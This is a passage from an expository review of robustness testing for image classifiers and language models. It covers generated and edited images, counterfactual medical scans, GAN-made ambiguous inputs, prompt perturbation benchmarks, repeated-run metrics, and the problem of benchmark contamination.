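| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

The starting accuracies are high. This ResNet-50 gets 91% here, compared with 80% on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. This is partly due to the choice of classes. Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that using only the 100 chosen classes overstates the starting accuracy, although the average fall was similar. The filter probably contributes too, since it removes pictures that are hard to recognise.

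DINOv2's good result may also partly reflect how the pictures were filtered. The filter relies on CLIP and DINOv2, so it is more likely to discard pictures that these two networks misread, which could make classifiers built on them look better than they are. Such classifiers do have the smallest losses in the benchmark, but they were also trained on far larger datasets than ImageNet, so their ranking may well be deserved. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

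ConvNeXt-B leads DeiT3-B by two points on unaltered pictures, but the lead disappears by strength 2.5. The order can reverse within a single kind of change. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low strengths of painting style and more at high ones, though the order stayed the same at every strength of cartoon style. Rankings also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast rule, so generated pictures aren't the cause. A developer who picks a model by its average accuracy loss may pick the wrong one for light or heavy snow.

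Many classifiers failed suddenly in cartoon style but gradually in snow, and the strength scale may be part of the reason. Most of the cartoon failure points lie around strength 1.5. The benchmark has no strengths between 1 and 1.5, so the pictures may turn into cartoons abruptly somewhere in that gap. An uneven scale can't explain why DeiT3's failures increased gradually in painting style while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at 1.5, because both classifiers received the same pictures.

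Dünkel and colleagues also compared architectures by adding up each model's loss of accuracy over all strengths of alteration and dividing by AlexNet's. Among models of similar size trained on the same photographs, VMamba, a visual state-space model, had the lowest score (0.574), followed by DeiT3 (0.610), ConvNeXt (0.686), ResNet-152 (0.790) and ViT (0.926). Correcting for accuracy on unaltered pictures put ConvNeXt ahead of DeiT3. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher starting accuracy accounted for the advantage.

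### Generated weather and real weather

For OOD-CV, the collection of real photographs on which a ResNet-50 did worse than on generated weather of any strength, Dünkel and colleagues report these results:

| Weather in the photograph | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7% |

Fog is the hardest condition here, as it was in the generated pictures, but with 24 photographs the standard error is about ten points, so the agreement is weak evidence. The last row, "unknown", is more informative. OOD-CV labels its photographs only as "weather", and Dünkel and colleagues sorted them with CLIP, leaving doubtful cases as "unknown". The classifier did no better on the unknown cases than on photographs with obvious rain or snow, which fits their explanation that something besides weather lowers accuracy throughout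 the collection.

A fine-tuning experiment provides further evidence that the CNS-Bench pictures are realistic. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of these pictures and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points. The generated styles evidently share something with real ones, though pictures can be useful for training without being accurate test pictures.

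Dünkel and colleagues name two remaining limits. The generator has biases from CLIP's training data, so a failure isn't always due to the intended change. Classifiers may also react to general differences between generated and real pictures. Comparing results at each strength with those at strength 0 removes much of this second effect, but only if the pictures look equally artificial at every strength.

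### The same patient on another scanner

CNS-Bench starts from a generated picture. A counterfactual image starts from a real one and shows how it might have looked if a single fact had been different. Stammel and colleagues use a variational autoencoder for this. Its encoder turns an image x into latent variables z, a compressed description that the network works out for itself, and its decoder g rebuilds the image from z and from recorded attributes a, such as the scanner type. Generating a counterfactual takes three steps:

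1. Infer the latent variables z of the real image x, given its actual attributes a.
2. Replace one attribute, for instance the scanner, to get a′.
3. Decode with the same latent variables: x̂ = g(z, a′).

The decoder receives the scanner type separately, so z ideally describes only the patient. Reusing z then keeps the ribs, heart and lungs in place while the appearance of the image changes. The tester gives the new image the original's diagnosis, as when a fixed rule alters the image. But nothing in the training specifically protects the diagnosis. Stammel and colleagues train the autoencoder without disease labels and claim only that it largely preserves the anatomy.

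The method assumes a causal graph in which the scanner type and, in the chest X-ray data, the patient's recorded sex both affect the image but not each other. If one hospital owned most of the newer scanners and also treated the sickest patients, the autoencoder's training data would pair newer scanners with more lung damage. The autoencoder might then add damage when used to simulate only a newer scanner, so the test would mix a change of equipment with a change of patients.

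A second assumption is that the data are enough to determine the counterfactual. If no patient has been imaged on both machines, several generators could reproduce each machine's images equally well but disagree about how a given patient's image would look on the other machine. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail in practice. They cautiously interpret changing the recorded sex as a test of sensitivity to anything that varies with recorded sex in the data, including how staff took the image.

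The generator must also be trained on images from the target scanner. Stammel and colleagues used images from all the scanners in each experiment, so a tester still needs images from the new machine, but not diagnoses for them. On chest X-rays and mammograms, the method's results matched those from real scanner changes more closely than results from altering brightness or contrast did. However, it does not produce a degradation curve, because scanner type is a category with no intermediate values.

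### Editing one region of an X-ray

RadEdit also begins with a real image, but it changes one region according to a text prompt. Pérez-García and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers that detect a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) rely on the air itself. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In CANDID-PTX, a dataset used to train such classifiers, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains.

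One test is to edit the pneumothorax out of an X-ray and leave the drain. This is difficult because a diffusion model trained on X-rays has also learned to associate the two. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, an earlier method that edits the whole image by text, the drain could disappear along with the pneumothorax. DiffEdit, which chooses the region to edit automatically, often included the drain in that region.

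RadEdit uses two masks, an edit mask over the pneumothorax and a keep mask over the drain. The program first works out noise values that would lead the diffusion model back to the original X-ray. It then reruns the denoising steps with the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest. At each step, the prompt acts only inside the edit mask, and the program restores the original inside the keep mask. Elsewhere the model may make small adjustments without following the prompt, which avoids a visible seam around the edited region. A separate model trained on X-rays and reports then scores how well the change in the image matches the change in the text, and the program discards edits that score too low.

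Pérez-García and colleagues used the same procedure to test COVID-19 classifiers. In one common arrangement of the training data, all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source. The team removed the signs of disease from positive X-rays and left the traces of the source. These edits are not label-preserving, because they deliberately change the correct answer. For both diseases, the researchers also tested a better-trained classifier to check whether the edits themselves caused the errors.

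| Classifier | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the air and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The edited sets contain only X-rays whose correct answer is "no disease", so a classifier that always gave that answer would score 100% on them. The two columns therefore describe different mixtures of cases, and the near-equal figures in the second row don't prove that the edits left no traces. The last column gives stronger evidence because it compares both classifiers on the same edited X-rays. The first classified 94.5% of them as COVID-19, and the second 24%. If editing traces were responsible, they would have to mislead one classifier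 and hardly affect the other. For pneumothorax, the edited set has about 630 images, whereas the real test set has only 16 with a drain and no pneumothorax.

To test a model on a change of hospital, RadEdit removes the disease from an image but keeps the look of the hospital's images, whereas the counterfactual method changes that look and leaves the disease in place. Stammel and colleagues point out that RadEdit's local edits don't produce a full counterfactual of the patient's image under a causal model. RadEdit needs no causal graph, but someone has to mark the regions with masks, and it assumes that the features to be separated mostly don't overlap. A drain lying directly over the pneumothorax, for example, would be in both masks.

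An experiment on outlining lungs shows how much the editing method can affect test results. Pérez-García and colleagues added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) to healthy X-rays and compared a model's lung outlines with the original ones, using the Dice score, where 100 means perfect overlap. A model trained on patients with many abnormalities scored 95.5 on the unedited images and 93.9 after RadEdit had added the fluid. With the best LANCE variant it scored 80.1, because LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs and the original outlines no longer fitted. A tester who had only the LANCE images might have wrongly attributed most of the 15-point drop to the model.

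RadEdit can't test how a model handles an enlarged heart, because enlarging the heart would change the correct lung outline. Pérez-García and colleagues note that testers must suspect a weakness before they can design an edit to expose it, and that a fall in performance may still reflect a poor edit.

### Generators aimed at a classifier's uncertainty

A generator can also be used to find difficult inputs without specifying a change such as snow. GASTeN, introduced by Cunha and colleagues in 2023, does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers z into images G(z) and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic.

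GASTeN works with classifiers that choose between two classes, such as the digits 3 and 5, and give a score C between 0 and 1. After the usual training, it adds a term to the generator's loss:

L = L_GAN + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|.

The first part of the loss rewards realistic images, and the second rewards images that the classifier scores near 0.5, its decision boundary. These aims conflict, and the weight α sets the balance between them. In *GASTeNv2*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues changed the network's architecture and replaced the second part, which used the distance from 0.5, with a Gaussian loss whose variance sets how far from 0.5 the scores may be. They generated 10,000 images of threes and fives for each of three small classifiers and counted those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

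| Version | Images near the boundary | FID to real digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,579–2,620 | 5.8–11.8 |
| New architecture | 4,595–6,756 | 20.5–24.7 |
| New architecture and Gaussian loss | 5,074–6,613 | 26.6–32.8 |

The newer versions hit the target more often, but their images are further from real digits. A person has to look at the images to judge whether a score of 0.5 is a fault. The score is appropriate if the image really is halfway between a 3 and a 5, but it shows a weakness in the classifier if a person sees an obvious 3.

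Images made for one classifier can't fairly be used to compare it with another. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues therefore replaced the single classifier with the average score of 50 classifiers, which differ in design and were trained on separate parts of the data. They call images with an average near 0.5 universally ambiguous. But the average would also be 0.5 if half the classifiers were sure an image was an 8 and the other half were sure it was a 9, even though none of them would be in doubt.

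They generated 5,000 such images at a time for three pairs of classes and tested two large networks, ConvNeXt and a ViT. The last two columns give the average distance of a network's score from 0.5 on the generated images. The largest possible distance is also 0.5.

| Classes | Accuracy on real images, ConvNeXt | Accuracy on real images, ViT | Distance, ConvNeXt | Distance, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
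| Digits 8 and 9 | 99.95% | 99.07% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Dresses and T-shirts | 98.30% | 93.97% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| X-rays with and without pneumonia | 95.38% | 90.63% | 0.49 | 0.41 |

ConvNeXt is more accurate on all three, but it almost always gives the generated images a confident score, typically about 0.98 or 0.02. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist might prefer the ViT for that reason. It is less clear for X-rays than for digits that the generated images should score 0.5. It's easy to see that a shape is between an 8 and a 9, but Teixeira and colleagues didn't have people label the generated X-rays. They suggest this as a further check.

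More recent work deals with larger images. Gomes (2026), in *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions*, uses Stable Diffusion, steered by a classifier's scores, to generate images that fall between two ImageNet classes, such as golden retriever and Labrador retriever. Gomes warns that synthetic data may introduce its own biases, and that defining stress poorly can lead to wrong findings or missed failures.

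None of these generators provides a scale for how strongly an input has been changed. A tester could generate images with target scores of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.5, since the Gaussian loss accepts any target, but this would order the images by the classifiers' output, not by how much the input changed.

The share of generated images on which a classifier does badly isn't a failure rate. Many of the images have no correct answer, so nobody can count errors on them. Even when people can agree on an answer, the images were generated to be difficult, so they don't show how often similar ones occur in practice. A generated test set would look the same for two hospitals with different proportions of ambiguous X-rays. Yet mistakes on those X-rays can add at most one percentage point to a hospital's overall error rate if one X-ray in a hundred is ambiguous, and up to twenty points if one in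 five is.

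## Altering questions put to language models

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer a written question, or prompt. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter or a thermometer reading a tenth of a degree too high, but can't change the wording of a prompt by such small amounts. For example, there is no sentence between "They were afraid" and "They were not afraid" that applies the change at a strength of 0.3. To move gradually away from a real prompt, a tester has to count or measure something other than strength.

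### Substitutes for a dial

The easiest way to measure a change in wording is to count edits. The edit distance between two sentences is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) lists small linguistic changes for testing language models, and three of its examples show why edit distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes.

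| Original | Altered | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy beat Tommy | Tommy was beaten by Billy | 5 | same |
| Bob sued Bill | Bill sued Bob | 2 | roles swapped |
| They were afraid of the robots | They were not afraid of the robots | 1 | reversed |

Distance in meaning sounds closer to what the tester wants. A network turns each sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the tester computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

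sim(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. But the value depends on the network that produced the vectors, and two sentences about the same robots in nearly the same words can get similar vectors even if only one contains "not". The tester therefore can't tell from a similarity of 0.95 whether the old answer still holds.

The number of added clauses or reasoning steps has a true zero and rises in whole units, but a longer question is often also harder. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) separates length from difficulty with logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. A core of clauses settles the answer, and the rest are distractors. The experimenters vary the core and the distractors separately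 to find out whether a model fails because the core demands more reasoning or because there is more to ignore. They also word each puzzle in six ways. A model that always answered "yes" could look accurate, so they require it to produce an assignment that works. The core and the distractors can both be adjusted gradually, but a program generates the puzzles, so no real question serves as the zero point.

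Each altered question needs a known correct answer. Rewording a question, changing its layout or adding typing errors is normally label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem changes the answer, but the tester can calculate the new one. A test that used only label-preserving changes would not detect a model that ignored every small change, because that model would look perfectly stable on reworded questions but fail as soon as a number changed.

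### One arithmetic problem in four versions

A language model might be given this problem: "Mia bakes 24 rolls. She packs them in bags of 6 and sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much money does she take in?"

| Version | Change to the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 24 ÷ 6 × 3 = 12 dollars |
| New name | "Mia" becomes "Tariq" | 12 dollars |
| New numbers | 96 rolls, bags of 8, 7 dollars a bag | 96 ÷ 8 × 7 = 84 dollars |
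| Irrelevant clause | adds "6 of the rolls are a little smaller than the rest" | 12 dollars |
| Extra step | adds "She spent 4 dollars on flour" and asks for her profit | 12 − 4 = 8 dollars |

Changing the name is the safest alteration because it clearly doesn't affect the cost. To change the numbers, the tester writes a template with x rolls, sold in bags of y at a price of z per bag. The answer is always xz/y, and y must divide x. A program can then produce any number of variants, but 96 ÷ 8 × 7 is harder to calculate than 24 ÷ 6 × 3, so a model that understood the problem may still get the arithmetic wrong.

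The irrelevant clause does not change the arithmetic. A model that subtracts the 6 small rolls before dividing gets 9 dollars, which looks as plausible as the correct answer, 12. The weakness of this version is that the clause is irrelevant only by convention. School problems seldom include unnecessary numbers, and a careful reader might wonder whether Mia sells the small rolls at all.

The extra step makes the problem different and longer, so some drop in accuracy is normal. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, solves 90% of two-step problems and 86% of three-step problems. Only a much larger drop would be a sign of brittleness.

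Adding a step to the question is different from adding one to the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) left the questions unchanged, put faults into these steps, and had 13 models finish the solution. Needless extra steps lowered accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. A planted arithmetic error lowered accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Errors in unit conversion still lowered accuracy by more than 5% in mid-sized models.

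### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were worried that models had been trained on the problems in GSM8K, a public collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. To build *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of these problems into templates like the one for Mia's rolls and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell consistently across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models did not genuinely reason.

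They also made harder versions of the questions by adding clauses that affected the answer, and accuracy fell further. In their most widely quoted result, adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%. Some models turned the clause into a calculation, such as subtracting Mia's small rolls. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

The fall on new names and numbers has since met a statistical objection. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, all of them open-weight, which means that their developers publish the trained network. Their starting point is that 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent tests, because the 50 variants of one template share its difficulty. They therefore give each template its own baseline:

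log( p / (1 − p) ) = uₜ + β·v + δ·γ.

Here p is the probability of a right answer, uₜ is how easy template t is for the model, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. A negative β means the model does worse on variants than on original questions from the same template. The term γ measures how large the numbers in the question are, and Długosz and colleagues first fit the equation without it. To see how much of β could be due to chance, they refit the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random resample of the templates.

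Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. To look for its causes, Długosz and colleagues defined γ as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question, so each additional digit adds about 1. For Mia's 24, 6 and 3, γ is 2.64, and for 96, 8 and 7 it is 3.73. They found that the variants in *GSM-Symbolic* contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. When they allowed for γ, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

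The researchers also changed the eight worked examples that precede each question in the prompt. Two new formats used plain English, and two others used short Python programs, which pass the arithmetic to an interpreter. For five of the eight models, the fall was not significant in any of the four formats. For Microsoft's phi-2, it remained significant in both plain-English formats.

The objection weakens the claim that models of that period depended on the exact wording of familiar problems, but it doesn't prove that they didn't. With only 100 templates, a real fall of a point or two could easily go undetected, so the twelve non-significant results don't show that there was no fall. Most models moved in the same direction, but that isn't conclusive either, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would do slightly worse on the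 variants. Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant-clause test and OpenAI's models, so their criticism doesn't cover the largest falls that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Arithmetic templates work only for problems with a formula. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, alter existing test questions of any subject without changing their answers. They use four groups of change:

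- word-level changes: typing errors, extra spaces, split or merged words, deleted function words
- padding: spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt
- augmentation: an added persona, emotional phrase or explanation
- paraphrase: rewording by the language model GPT-4o

Their main results come from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the six tests. The number after an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

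| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest fall is in the bottom row and matches the headline figure of about 21%. Each entry is the fall under the most damaging change in its group, so it overstates the effect of an average typing error. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues consider its results a lower bound on how well it can handle altered prompts.

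Letting a model reason before it answers only slightly reduces the harm from word-level changes. With a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer mistakes overall, but its loss under the three most harmful changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The paraphrases barely reduced the performance of any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that either the models cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o turned awkward questions into the tidy, standard prose that language models handle best. If the second explanation is right, the paraphrases moved the questions closer to the training data, and the test provides little evidence about how models cope with questions worded by a confused or hurried person.

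Romanou and colleagues also produced something close to a degradation curve by increasing the number of changes in each prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typing errors accumulated. Extra spaces and line breaks made little difference at any number, while quotation marks caused sharper falls at high numbers. A count of typing errors has a true zero, and a higher count means more damage to any one question. The count is less useful for comparing different questions, because five errors hardly matter in a page-long case description but can make a ten-word question unreadable. The share of damaged words would be a fairer scale.

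Combining two kinds of change usually lowered scores more than either did alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order in which the two changes were applied.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues report that wording can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. This doesn't mean that half the score comes from wording. They record a 1 or a 0 for every question under every change, and split the variance of all these numbers into two parts:

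Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance of the average result across questions, and reflects that some questions are harder for the model than others. V_prompt is the average variance within a question, and is above zero only if rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y).

Suppose a test has four questions. A model gets two right in every wording, one wrong in every wording, and one right in half the wordings. Its average result is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the result on the last question varies with the wording, and its variance of 0.25, averaged over four questions, gives V_prompt = 0.0625. The brittleness score is therefore 0.0625 ÷ 0.234, or about 27%.

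The brittleness score can mislead in comparisons between models. A model that gets every question right in 19 of 20 wordings has an accuracy of 95% and a brittleness score of 100%, since all questions are equally hard for it, while a model that always misses the same half of the questions has an accuracy of 50% and a brittleness score of zero. In practice, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than about 25% in the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA it accounted for over half. Romanou and colleagues suspect that many models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these tests, which leaves wording as the main source of differences.

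Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't separate this randomness from the effect of wording and treat V_prompt as an upper bound. They also found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

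### Changes of grammar and meaning

Otmakhova and colleagues cover a wider range of language, from spelling and punctuation to negation, casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. GPT-4o wrote the altered sentences. Four people then checked each one and chose its correct answer again, because some changes alter the answer. Each combination of change and task has around 100 altered examples.

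One task is to decide whether the last turn of a conversation contradicts the earlier ones. The table shows how four models' results changed. Otmakhova and colleagues trained two older models, BERT and T5, for the task and gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 only instructions.

| Change | BERT | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | −1.9 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Active to passive | +2.9 | −2.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
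| Subject and object swapped | −8.5 | −7.2 | −11.5 | −1.5 |
| Negation | −21.4 | −21.5 | −18.5 | −23.7 |

The figures in the table are changes in accuracy, weighted so that a fall from a high score counts for more. Each figure is (B − A) · log A / log 100, where A is the original score and B is the new one. A fall from 90 to 80 counts as 9.8 and a fall from 50 to 40 as 8.5, so the figures are close to ordinary percentage points.

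Each of the roughly one hundred conversations counts for about a point, so the small changes in score for punctuation and the passive voice come from a few conversations each. The large drops come from swapping roles and adding negation, which affect the meaning. A model that gets the answer wrong after a "not" is added may have kept its old answer when it should have changed it. Otmakhova and colleagues think the models relied on matching words between the last turn and the earlier ones rather than on the logic of the conversation.

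Natural rewordings that keep the meaning can also hurt performance more than a stray comma. The older models BERT and GPT-2 often mistook casual replies for contradictions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 were worse at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the sentences were in Singlish. The most harmful change depends on the task. Capital letters greatly affected how well models found the names in a text, but negation had no effect.

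### Right once and right every time

All of these scores treat an answer as simply right or wrong, although a model may be right on one run and wrong on the next. Two measures deal with repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent,

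pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for a mathematician who can check a proof and may need only one success in four, while pass^4 is more relevant to a pharmacy whose software reads prescriptions, since every answer needs to be right.

Pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, can hide sensitivity to wording. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) compares how well language models write computer-checkable proofs of theorems and of equivalent rewritings. With one attempt per statement, one of the models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, proved 58.9% of the originals and 56.0% of the rewritten versions. With eight attempts, it proved 77.5% and 76.7%, so the gap shrank from 2.9 to 0.8 percentage points.

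*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter measure to elementary questions. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts with text or images, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in every run, which requires sixteen correct answers when each variant is run four times.

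They tested 18 models. The best five got 96–98% of single attempts right and got at least one answer right in every family. On average, these five got every answer right in only 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share with every answer right.

The strict score is lower partly because a model must get all sixteen answers in a family right. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass 0.97^16, or 61%, of the families. The best models passed 86%, so their mistakes must cluster in a minority of families. Since 2–4% of all their answers were wrong, a failed family contained on average about two to four and a half wrong answers out of sixteen, so most answers were right even in those families. A model that always fails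 one variant can get the same family score as one that makes random errors across all four, but only the first is brittle in the sense of reacting to a small change in the input. A tester can tell them apart by computing pass^4 for each prompt and comparing it with the family score.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

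Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that limits what the scores mean. They started each family from a seed prompt, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models (two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four runs. This excludes everyday questions that all five models always got right, so a score of 85.8% doesn't mean that a model is unreliable on one everyday question in seven. The rule also lets in some questions by luck. If every model had a 3% chance of a random error each time it answered a question, there would be at least one error in the twenty runs 46% of the time.

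Each family contains four neighbouring variants that aren't ranked by distance from the seed question, so its results can't form a degradation curve. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months. Google has asked the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so new questions would still be selected for difficulty.

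### How long results about language models last

Models change enough within half a year that a result from 2024 may no longer hold in late 2026. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size across release dates, then divided the trend's value for September 2026 by the originally published effect size. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

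| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the 50 findings, such as those on invented references, flattery of the user and social biases, have little to do with altered questions. The closest match among the expired findings is that models which add well in base 10 fail in other bases. The sum 14 + 25 is 39 in base 10 and 41 in base 8, so the tester can change one condition of a familiar task and still know the right answer. A related finding is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction, such as the name of an actor's mother, may fail when asked for the mother's son. That effect has weakened but not disappeared. Of the nine findings about reasoning, five have expired.

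The fitted trend determines whether a finding counts as expired, so an expired finding can still hold for some models. The study is also very recent, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that Queen and Zou put it online on 2 November without waiting for peer review. Turner defends this because formal publication can take longer than a finding lasts. His example is a journal article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of coverage in *Nature*, puts the average life of a finding at about 16 months. By that standard, *GSM-Symbolic* and the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are old enough to need repeating before anyone applies them to current models.

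### Distance from unknown training data

Testers know exactly which photographs an image classifier trained on ImageNet learned from, but developers of commercial language models generally don't publish their training data. A tester who changes the name and numbers in a GSM8K problem can tell how far the new problem is from the original, but can only guess whether it is near the training data, which may contain the original problem, many like it, or none.

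The score on the unaltered question can also be an unreliable baseline. In the image tests, the score at zero strength came from held-out photographs, but a language model may have memorised a published problem. If so, its score on the original is too high, which accounts for part of the fall on the variants.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for such inflation with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had learned to solve such problems in general should do equally well on both sets. Many did, including the leading GPT and Claude models of the time, but some others lost accuracy on the new problems, by up to 13% according to the researchers' summary. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set.

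Zhang and colleagues then measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, though the association was moderate (r² = 0.32). They infer that some models had partly memorised the test, but that this doesn't fully explain the losses. Developers can also overfit a model indirectly, by collecting training problems that resemble the test or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it. Even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

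Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed the uncertainty by training small language models from scratch on data they made themselves. The tasks applied two operations to strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ, and the other shifts the letters' positions, which can turn NOPQ into OPQN. The models learned to write out the intermediate strings as a chain of thought.

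Zhao and colleagues knew every training example, so they could control how test questions differed from the training data. They tried new combinations of familiar operations, operations absent from training, strings and chains of different lengths, and changed prompt formats. The models were almost perfect on questions like those in training but did badly on questions that were even moderately different. Sometimes they wrote sensible-looking steps that led to a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is a mirage outside that data.

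The obvious objection is that small models may not represent large ones. A network trained only on a few operations on strings of letters is unlikely to learn a more general rule, whereas a model trained on descriptions of many procedures might. Evidence from larger models is mixed. In the *Brittlebench* results, padding lowered the performance of the 8-billion-parameter Llama about three times as much as that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but word-level changes lowered performance by similar amounts, 9.4% and 7.5% respectively. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that size protected models well against planted arithmetic errors but less well against unit-conversion errors. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a large model with fully published training data would test the objection directly.

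## Checking that altered inputs are realistic and keep their correct answers

A tester who changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem can work out the new answer, but nobody can calculate whether a photograph with added snow still shows a bus, or whether a real scanner could have produced an altered X-ray. If the snow hides the bus completely, a model that fails to identify it may not have made an error. If no camera could take such a picture, a model's error on it matters little to its users.

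### Three meanings of "realistic"

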